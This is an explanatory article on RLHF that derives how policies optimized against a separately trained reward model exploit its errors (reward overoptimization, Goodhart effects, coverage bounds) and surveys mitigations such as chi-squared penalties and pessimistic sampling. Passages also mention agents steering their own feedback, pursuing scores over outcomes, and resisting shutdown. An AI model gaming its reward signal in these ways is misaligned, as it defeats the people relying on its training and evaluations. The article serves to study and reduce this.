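# Safety properties lost when reward models and policies are separate components

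## What changes when the reward model is trained apart from the policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Engineers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or polite. It usually involves two models. A *reward model* learns from human judgements to give behaviour a numerical score. A *policy*, the model that acts or writes responses, then goes through further training to earn high scores. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over actions given a situation; for a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model using RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, revised September 2026), lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and NVIDIA's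 Nemotron among the other models trained this way.

The reward model's scores approximate the *true reward*, which is what the designers or users want. The model learns this approximation from a limited set of judgements, and the true reward itself appears nowhere in the system. At this stage, the policy learns only from the scores.

When the reward model is trained apart from the policy, uncertainty about what people want no longer affects how the policy acts. The policy receives a single number as its score, however little evidence supports it. By contrast, an apprentice joiner who is unsure whether a customer wants a table stained asks before staining it. Several safety properties that researchers have proved or argued for depend on this link between uncertainty and action. Other safety properties are easier to secure without it, which is one reason some people defend the separation.

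### From comparisons to a score

Training starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, to respond to requests. Annotators then compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The label records only that preference, so the reward model has to infer from many other comparisons whether correctness, length or caution led to it.

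The standard tool for the inference is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$ gives, for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

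Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time with a one-point lead and about 88% with a two-point lead.

To train the reward model, engineers adjust its parameters so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

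$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the preferred response two points above the other and about 2.13 when it scores it two points below, so most of the change to the model comes from comparisons it ranks wrongly. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicted the next word, has been replaced with a small linear layer. The new layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Lambert notes that engineers commonly make only one pass through the comparisons, because the model overfits on more.

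Scores of this kind have no fixed zero. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 7.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. It doesn't show that a response is good, or even that it is better than a response that scored 6 on a different prompt.

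A single scale also cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because they attend to a different quality in each pair. No three scores can reproduce that pattern. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that researchers have observed such cycles in real preference data, and that the trained policy then depends heavily on which pairs the dataset happened to contain. The reward model still gives each answer a score, and the scores don't show that the people who compared the answers had no consistent ranking.

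### From a score to a policy

With the reward model in hand, the second stage of training changes the policy so that its responses score well. Maximizing the score alone tends to go wrong, because the policy can drift into strange responses that the reward model happens to rate highly. The usual objective therefore adds a charge for drifting. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the *reference policy*, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage begins, the aim is to maximize

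$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The left-hand term is the expected score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ: it averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence.

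This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and treat the probability of each response as an unknown, subject to all of them summing to one. At the maximum, a small change in any one probability brings no gain, which requires

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

for every response, where $\lambda$ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for $\pi$ gives

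$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Zhao gives the proof in full, and the formula is by now textbook material, as in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In words: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and rescale. The missing zero of the Bradley–Terry scores does no harm here, because an amount added to every score for a prompt cancels when $Z(x)$ rescales the result.

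The smaller $\beta$ is, the more strongly the optimal policy favors higher-scoring responses. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their scores are one point apart, then at $\beta = 10$ the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response about 52% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ it does so about 73% of the time, which is as often as annotators would pick that response. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the lower-scoring response in fewer than one case in 20,000.

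Suppose the one-point lead was a mistake and people would in fact like the two responses equally. The formula applies to a mistaken lead exactly as it does to a real one, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a slight error in the reward model becomes a near-total preference in the policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also warns that errors that look minor while the reward model is learning can grow once a policy optimizes against it. A high $\beta$ limits the damage from these errors, but it also limits the improvement from accurate rewards, because $\beta$ scales the effect of every reward difference, whether or not it is correct.

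Engineers approximate the optimal policy because there are far too many possible responses to compute it directly. In each round of training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses slightly more likely. The algorithm often uses a *critic*, a learned estimate of future reward that makes the updates more stable. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), recent pipelines for language models often compare several responses to the same prompt with one another instead of using a separate critic.

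The setting is also narrower than reinforcement learning in general. Lambert describes episodes in which the policy gets a prompt from a dataset and gives one response, the response is scored, and the episode ends. The response does not affect which prompt comes next. Many problems that worry safety researchers, such as an agent acting to change its own later feedback, cannot arise within such an episode. They can arise when the policy is an agent working over many steps, or when its responses go back to annotators and become training data for the next reward model.

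### Why researchers split the work

Learning from human feedback and the case for a separate reward model both predate conversational language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting the problem in two. A reward model learns from feedback what the user wants, and an agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The two processes ran side by side, with the user giving feedback while the agent trained. An influential 2017 experiment had worked in much the same way. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from the comparisons while the agent pursued the predicted reward.

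The language-model pipeline runs its stages in sequence. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, became the standard recipe. Lambert gives its approximate scale as 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the final optimization. The reward model and the policy can therefore be separate in two ways. They may have separate parameters, and the reward model may also stop learning before the policy starts. Leike and colleagues argued for separate parameters. The fixed order came with later practice, and an engineer can drop it without merging the models.

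The main argument for training the reward model separately is that judging is often easier than doing. Most people can tell a good summary from a poor one faster than they can write a good one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this in their programme, but note that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as finding it, unless the answer comes with an explanation. If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Liu and colleagues add that annotators can compare two responses for tone, politeness or creativity, even though there is no single correct response for a model to copy.

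Another reason to train the reward model separately was to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. Reinforcement learning takes a great many attempts. At the time of the 2018 paper, an agent might need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game, and no person could comment on every move. Once a reward model has learned from a modest number of labels, it can score any number of new attempts, and engineers can keep it when they replace the policy with a more capable one. But reusing it works only if the old labels are informative about the new policy's behaviour, and a more capable policy is more likely to produce responses unlike any that an annotator has seen.

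A separate reward model also helps engineers diagnose failures. If a policy misbehaves, they can feed the bad response to the reward model. A high score means that the reward model learned the wrong thing, while a low score suggests that the problem lies in the policy's own training. Leike and colleagues counted this among the chief advantages of the approach, and a merged system loses at least part of it. They also made the stronger claim that whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for.

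In practice, that understanding is hard to get. A scalar reward model is a large neural network that outputs a single number, and engineers mostly learn about it by trying it on examples. Generative reward models write a critique before they give a verdict, which gives engineers more to examine. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes them as more interpretable and accurate than scalar models, but a readable critique may not reflect what produced the verdict.

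In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues hoped that a correct reward function would remove a whole class of safety problems, including harmful side effects, resistance to being switched off and cheating when unsupervised. They argued that if acceptable behaviour is possible, then there is a reward function whose optimal policies are all acceptable, for instance one that gives reward only while the agent's history remains acceptable. The argument is sound, but the hard part is learning such a function, which relies on their separate assumption that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. The argument doesn't establish how accurate the model must be, or what a powerful optimizer would do with a reward function that is nearly right. They cautioned that success was not guaranteed.

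By 2026 the two-stage pipeline is one part of a longer process. In Lambert's account, developers combine fine-tuning on examples, preference training by RLHF and related methods, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, put most of their effort into checkable problems, but returned to preference reward models in the final stage to improve its general behaviour. Several of the newest recipes train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. Developers thus use learned reward models for a narrower range of tasks than before, but still rely on them where no program can check the answer,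 which includes advice, tone and much of what people mean by safe conduct.

### Three ways of keeping the work together

A *unified learner* does not use separately trained parts to work out what people want and to choose what to do. The term covers designs that have little else in common.

The simplest alternative to a separate reward model uses no reward at all. Engineers fit one model directly to demonstrated behaviour, as in supervised fine-tuning, where people write good answers and the model learns to predict them. Training uses the same next-word loss as pretraining, counted over the answer but not the prompt. The model learns the goal and how to achieve it together, and there is no score for the policy to exploit. However, the method depends on the demonstrators. Leike and colleagues observed that learning from demonstrations requires people who already know how to do the task nearly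 as well as possible, and seldom leads to performance far beyond theirs. Lambert stresses that this training shows, word by word, what a particular good answer looks like, but gives no examples of what to avoid. There is also no separate component that an engineer could inspect to find out what goal the model has learned.

In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The AI starts with a range of possible reward functions, updates their probabilities as it observes the human's actions, and considers all the remaining possibilities when choosing each action. Because learning and acting are part of the same decision problem, the AI can calculate the value of asking a question. If two readings of a request are equally likely and acting on the wrong one would have bad consequences, asking is better than guessing. The standard pipeline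 can't make this calculation because it reduces all the evidence to a single best-fitting reward function before the policy begins to optimize. Assistance games are mainly a theoretical model, and solving one exactly is feasible only for small problems.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes giving up scalar reward models in a large commercial system. Rules or test cases check responses where they can. For everything else, DeepSeek's engineers prepare rubrics, which are written criteria for a good response, and the network that writes the responses also grades them. Reinforcement learning improves the grading and the writing together. The company reports highly robust scoring from only a small, varied set of human annotations, which it attributes to the network using its own reasoning when it grades. Its description of the method does not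 quantify the gain in robustness.

DeepSeek unified the policy and reward model in one network. The system still produces a judgement and optimizes towards it, so a model that misunderstands what makes medical advice sound may write bad advice and then approve it. Separate models offer limited protection against this. In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and may carry the same misunderstandings. Direct preference optimization merges the two in a different sense. It fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and one can calculate an *implicit reward* from the policy's own probabilities.

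### The guarantees in question

Researchers have attributed five guarantees to various kinds of learners, drawing on separate literatures. Statistical learning theory covers whether accurate prediction leads to good decisions. Formal work on reward learning covers whether an agent can steer what it is learning, and work on assistance games covers when it has reason to consult a human. The concern that an agent will pursue good evaluations comes from more informal arguments about the goals that training produces. The theory of actor-critic algorithms, in which a policy and a critic learn together, covers whether updates go in the right direction. No single theorem unites the five, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

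If the reward model is frozen before policy training starts, the policy cannot influence what the reward model learns, so the guarantee against steering holds trivially. But freezing also means that the reward model gets no new labels for the unfamiliar responses the policy comes to produce, which is where the connection between an accurate reward model and a good policy is weakest.

| Guarantee | Assumption it needs |
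|---|---|
| Accuracy carries over: a reward model that predicts judgements well leads to good decisions | *Coverage*: the comparison data represent the behaviour that the optimized policy ends up producing |
| The agent cannot steer its own reward learning | Learning only uncovers facts that the agent's actions do not alter |
| The agent has reason to ask and to defer | The agent remains uncertain about the true reward and treats human behaviour as evidence about it |
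| The agent pursues the outcome and not the score | Evaluations serve the agent as information about its goal and do not become the goal |
| The agent's updates point the right way | The estimate behind each update keeps pace with the policy, and its errors do not tilt the direction of the update |

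## Does an accurate reward model guarantee a good policy?

A model that only copies demonstrations has a guarantee that holds whatever people turn out to want. Suppose a demonstrator answers a prompt by drawing from a distribution $p$ over responses, and the imitator draws from a distribution $q$. Let the true reward $r^*$ be any function that values each response between 0 and 1. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[r^*]\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

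TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of responses. For any reward between 0 and 1, the expected reward under $p$ and under $q$ differs by at most TV. Pinsker's inequality bounds TV in terms of the KL divergence. If the KL divergence is 0.02, the imitator's expected reward is within 0.1 of the demonstrator's. This holds for every such reward, whether it measures politeness or a quality nobody has thought to measure.

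Supervised training reduces this same divergence. The average next-word loss on the demonstrator's answers equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ plus the demonstrator's unpredictability, which training cannot change. The imitator acts directly from the distribution it has learned, so there is no later step in which a small error could grow.

The bound weakens as responses get longer, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each word. If each of 500 words contributes 0.001, the divergence is 0.5 and so is the bound, which is little use for a reward that runs from 0 to 1. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a sharper result for demonstrators who always act the same way in a given situation. It bounds the loss by a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far two distributions differ. That quantity never exceeds the KL divergence,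 by a standard inequality in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026). The loss is therefore bounded by a multiple of the KL divergence instead of its square root, and with $n$ demonstrations it can shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

An imitator guaranteed to be within 0.1 of its demonstrator is also at most 0.1 better. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a forum essay in favour of teaching good behaviour during pretraining, argues informally that if 99% of the training data is good and 1% is bad, a capable imitator should behave well about 99% of the time, whereas training on ratings will push a policy toward whatever the rater overrates. The essay concludes that developers should stop using reinforcement learning for alignment. The bound supports the premise, at least on prompts like those in the training data, but it also keeps the imitator near the demonstrator's level, and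 surpassing the demonstrators was a main reason for using reward models.

### What accuracy on the data is worth

Now suppose that a reward model $\hat r$ learns from responses with distribution $\mu$, and that a policy $\pi$ then optimizes its scores. The difference between the policy's predicted value and its true value is an average over the policy's own responses. One can rewrite it as an average over the training data by weighting each response by $\pi/\mu$, the factor by which the policy has made it more common:

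$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,(\hat r - r^*)\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^{2}\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]} \;=\; \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\big)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The term $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the data, and $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[(\pi/\mu-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for differences between scores, which suits Bradley–Terry rewards because they have no fixed zero.

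The coverage factor $1+\chi^2$ equals the average of $\pi/\mu$ over the policy's responses. If the policy gives responses with the same distribution as the data, the factor is 1 and the gap is at most $\varepsilon$. If the policy always gives one response that made up a thousandth of the data, the factor is 1,000. A page of text may have had a probability of $10^{-50}$ in the data distribution, so for language models the factor has no practical limit. Collecting more data of the same kind lowers $\varepsilon$ but doesn't change the coverage factor, which depends on which responses the policy gives after the reward model has been trained.

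A better optimizer cannot remove this dependence entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers every method that selects responses using samples from a reference policy and scores from an imperfect reward model. For each such method, there is a problem on which it falls short of some policy with coverage factor at most $C$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. This lower bound matches the upper bound apart from the constant.

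If a reward model's error never exceeds $\delta$ on any response, its prediction of any policy's value is off by at most $\delta$. A lemma in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that if the reward changes by no more than a small amount everywhere, the best action's lead shrinks by at most twice that amount, so an action with a larger lead remains the best. But a test on sampled responses can only estimate the reward model's average error, not certify its largest error.

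### One bad score in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, which also supplied the reward model's training data. Half the responses have a true reward of 1 and half have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives a 2 to one response whose true reward is 0. Its mean absolute error is 0.002 and its mean squared error 0.004.

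The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the weight of each good response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and the weight of the faulty one by $e^{2/\beta}$. The good responses outnumber the faulty one 500 to one, so at a high $\beta$ they are still more likely in total. The faulty response becomes more likely than all of them together when $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 500, which means $\beta$ is below about 0.16.

| Policy | Probability of the faulty response | Predicted score | True reward | Actual gap | Bound on the gap |
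|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Always the top score | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The predicted score rises all the way down the table, but the true reward peaks at about 0.92 and then collapses. No value of $\beta$ does better, because the policy starts giving the faulty response before it has stopped giving the ordinary bad ones.

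The bound is exact for the policy that always picks the top-scoring response. Its coverage factor is 1,000, and $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.004} = 2$, which equals the difference between the predicted score of 2 and the true reward of 0. Cauchy–Schwarz is loose when the responses a policy makes more likely differ from those the reward model scores wrongly. Here they are the same response, because optimization moved the policy to the response with the mistakenly high score.

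An engineer who checked the reward model on 100 fresh samples from the reference policy would miss the fault about 90% of the time. Clipping all scores at 1 would fix this example, because the faulty response would then only tie with 500 good ones. In practice, nobody knows where to clip, because scores aren't comparable across prompts.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the example, the policy failed only after moving far from the reference policy. At $\beta=0.1$ its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 6.7, close to the maximum of 6.9. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the divergence small does not always prevent failure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

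Their result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)\to\infty$ for every $t>0$. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, and a policy shifts just enough probability to give responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases. This adds 10 to its expected score. The resulting KL divergence is roughly $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$, where $\alpha$ is the new probability of those responses and $q$ the old one, which comes to less than 0.1. If the policy instead gives responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 cases, the gain is again 10, but the divergence is under 0.0002. A policy can therefore raise its predicted reward by any amount with almost no KL penalty.

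If the error has a light tail, the policy can't get the same gain with only a small divergence. For example, if the chance of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, a gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10 at a threshold of 1,000, and raising the threshold further doesn't reduce it.

A policy that exploits heavy-tailed errors in this way gains nothing in true reward if the true reward is light-tailed. It doesn't lose much either. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies, as it did for the imitator, that any policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy performs about as well as the reference policy. A tight KL limit therefore preserves what the model could already do, but it doesn't ensure that a rising score reflects an improvement.

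Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering $\beta$ raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. They concede that independence seems not to hold in practice. It doesn't hold in the 1,000-response example, where the error occurs on a worthless response.

Strictly, no distribution over a finite set of texts can be heavy-tailed, but a reward model's scores could still look heavy-tailed within the range a policy could reach. Kwa and colleagues tested this on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses generated by a chat model looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens were less clear for the larger model, though still compatible with a light tail. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using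 the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, too little to justify the resulting divergence of about 13. These tests measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors, but light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely. Even if the errors were heavy-tailed, policies that exploit them are one family among many that score well, so whether training finds them depends on its dynamics.

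### Charging for coverage directly

The bound on the gap contains $\chi^2$, while the standard penalty charges for KL. The two can differ enormously: at $\beta = 0.1$ in the example, the KL divergence is 6.7 and the chi-squared divergence about 955. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty should charge for the quantity that governs the error. With $\tfrac12\chi^2$ in place of KL, the optimal policy for a given prompt becomes

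$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its score above a threshold, and no longer exponentially. If scores span a range $R$, the policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, where the KL penalty allows a factor of order $e^{R/\beta}$.

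In the 1,000-response example, the chi-squared policy earns a true reward of 0.75 at $\beta=1$, 0.99 at 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.90 at 0.01. At $\beta=0.001$, it gives only the faulty response. Equal values of $\beta$ aren't comparable across the two penalties, so the fair comparison is between the highest true reward each can achieve, which is above 0.99 for chi-squared and 0.92 for KL.

The reason it works takes two lines. For any positive $\beta$, the coverage bound satisfies

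$$\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,(1+\chi^2) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Subtracting the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ cancels the coverage term, so a policy's penalized score can exceed its true reward by at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$, however far the policy moves. This is a form of *pessimism*, the reinforcement learning principle that an agent working from fixed data should value each option at the low end of what the data allow. The penalty leads the policy to miss some good responses that rarely appear in the data, but it also removes the advantage of high scores that the data don't support.

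Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that is relative to the data for a small modification of direct preference optimization. With enough comparisons, the policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, and it is never much worse than the reference policy. The guarantee does not extend to good behaviour that the data leave out. The proof requires that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the penalized optimum, and that its implicit rewards stay within a known range. The strongest form of the guarantee also requires tuning $\beta$ to how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, which nobody knows in advance. The number of comparisons required grows exponentially with the range of the true reward.

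Without the Bradley–Terry condition, preferences can form cycles, and the same paper proves that covering one good policy is then no longer enough. It describes two problems and shows that any algorithm must fail by a constant amount on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

To test the modified algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize forum posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with baseline ones. At a standard setting, with $\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons and ordinary direct preference optimization won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% and the ordinary one 38.0%. With four passes and $\beta$ ten times lower, the new method won 51.6% and the ordinary one 0.5%. The chi-squared term therefore helped most when training was longer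 and $\beta$ was lower, but it didn't stop the win rate from falling with longer training at $\beta=0.05$.

*Best-of-N* sampling is a simpler way to limit coverage. The system draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. This makes each response at most $N$ times as likely as before, so the coverage factor is at most $N$ and the gap at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. On the 1,000 responses, the expected true reward is 0.99 for $N=10$, 0.90 for $N=100$ and 0.37 for $N=1000$. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does decline this way on some problems, so the decline isn't just a result of loose analysis. $N$ has to be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid bad ones that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

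Their pessimistic alternative draws responses in the same way but accepts each with a probability based on the chi-squared formula. Drawing more candidates then can't push the policy's performance below a level fixed by $\beta$. They compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using 8,192 candidates per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences in the study were within the noise, even though the pessimistic method used the best $\beta$ of those tried. The researchers suspect that tasks with right-or-wrong answers suit best-of-N, since their theory predicts near-optimal results for it there.

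### Reward error under exponential reweighting

Several analyses from 2026 keep the KL penalty and examine how its exponential factor affects an imperfect reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward model that must first learn which feature of the input determines the reward. Inputs are random points in a high-dimensional space, and the true reward depends only on position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network finds this direction and then fits the curve that relates position to reward. During training, an example's weight grows exponentially with its observed reward, so that the network is most accurate where the policy will concentrate.

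The weighting helps the network find the direction, as long as $\beta$ stays above a threshold that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Below that threshold, the network may fit a few misleading examples. Once the network has found the direction, $\beta$ can be lowered, but the usual trade-off between capturing reward and amplifying errors limits how far. Higuchi and colleagues derive a range of workable values, which narrows when the weights come from an imperfect proxy for the reward.

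Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which responses people should label before the optimization starts. They bound the *regret*, meaning how far the policy falls short, on the KL-penalized objective with the true reward, of the policy that optimized the true reward directly. In the notation used here,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}\big(r^*-\hat r\big),$$

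where $\rho$ is the distribution of the labelled responses. $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy on the path between the one optimized for $\hat r$ and the one optimized for $r^*$ favours a response over $\rho$. The variance replaces the mean squared error because adding a constant to every score changes nothing. On the 1,000 responses, with labels from the reference policy, the bound is 0.008 at $\beta=1$ against an actual regret of 0.004. At $\beta=0.1$ it is about 20 against 1.6, so it signals the danger without estimating its size.

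The main case study by Dandapanthula and colleagues resembles the example above. A model nearly always gives a good output but occasionally gives one of many bad ones, all of which an automated judge overrates. If each label corrects only the output it is attached to, sampling from the model itself requires roughly 1/*p* times as many labels as the best scheme, where *p* is the chance of a bad output. The better scheme, *envelope sampling*, oversamples outputs that would become common under some reward close to the judge's. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, exploitation of the judge persisted after corrections based on the model's ordinary outputs but decreased after corrections based on envelope samples. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's, and the researchers acknowledge that one typically can't verify this.

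The exponential factor can also build up unnoticed in training methods that reset the reference policy to the latest policy after each round, because each round applies the factor again. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives this effect for diffusion models, the kind behind most image generators. With a fixed reward and exact optimization, $K$ rounds at a given $\beta$ produce the same policy as one round at $\beta/K$. In the 1,000-response example, ten rounds at the safe-looking $\beta=1$ produce the policy for $\beta=0.1$, and the true reward falls from 0.73 after one round to 0.02 after ten.

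### How typical is the worst case?

The lower bounds show that bad cases exist, but not how often they arise in training. Much depends on whether the reward model overrates or underrates responses. If the reward model in the example instead scores all the worthless responses correctly but gives one good response a score of −1, the mean squared error is still 0.004. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the true reward is now above 0.999, because the policy avoids the underrated response and has 499 other good ones to choose from. Mean squared error therefore doesn't distinguish the harmless mistake from the disastrous one. In their best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the tightest measure of error and that their bounds may be conservative.

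Real training also stops well short of the exact optimum. An algorithm such as PPO reinforces responses that the policy has produced, so it would soon find a faulty response with a probability of one in a thousand but would almost never find one with a probability of one in a trillion. A neural network could still drift gradually towards the rarer response if that response shared features with common ones. The bounds here treat responses as separate items, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely this drift is.

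*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a more encouraging picture of average behaviour. It measures the gain in a "gold" reward, which stands in for the true reward, as the reward model is trained on more comparisons. The best gain from best-of-N grows slowly but steadily, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same pattern appears when exponential reweighting over pools of 8,192 responses replaces best-of-N. However, each measurement takes the highest gain over a range of values of $N$, so the result assumes that optimization stops at the right point. The reward model's own score can't be used to find that point because it is still rising there.

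## What happens when a policy is optimized against a fixed reward model?

To find when optimization should stop, researchers need a measure of true reward that isn't used in training. Human raters could provide one, but measuring true reward throughout optimization takes a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies against these proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

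The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. They fitted the gain in gold score, $R$, with one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning. With $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, which differ between the two methods,

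$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

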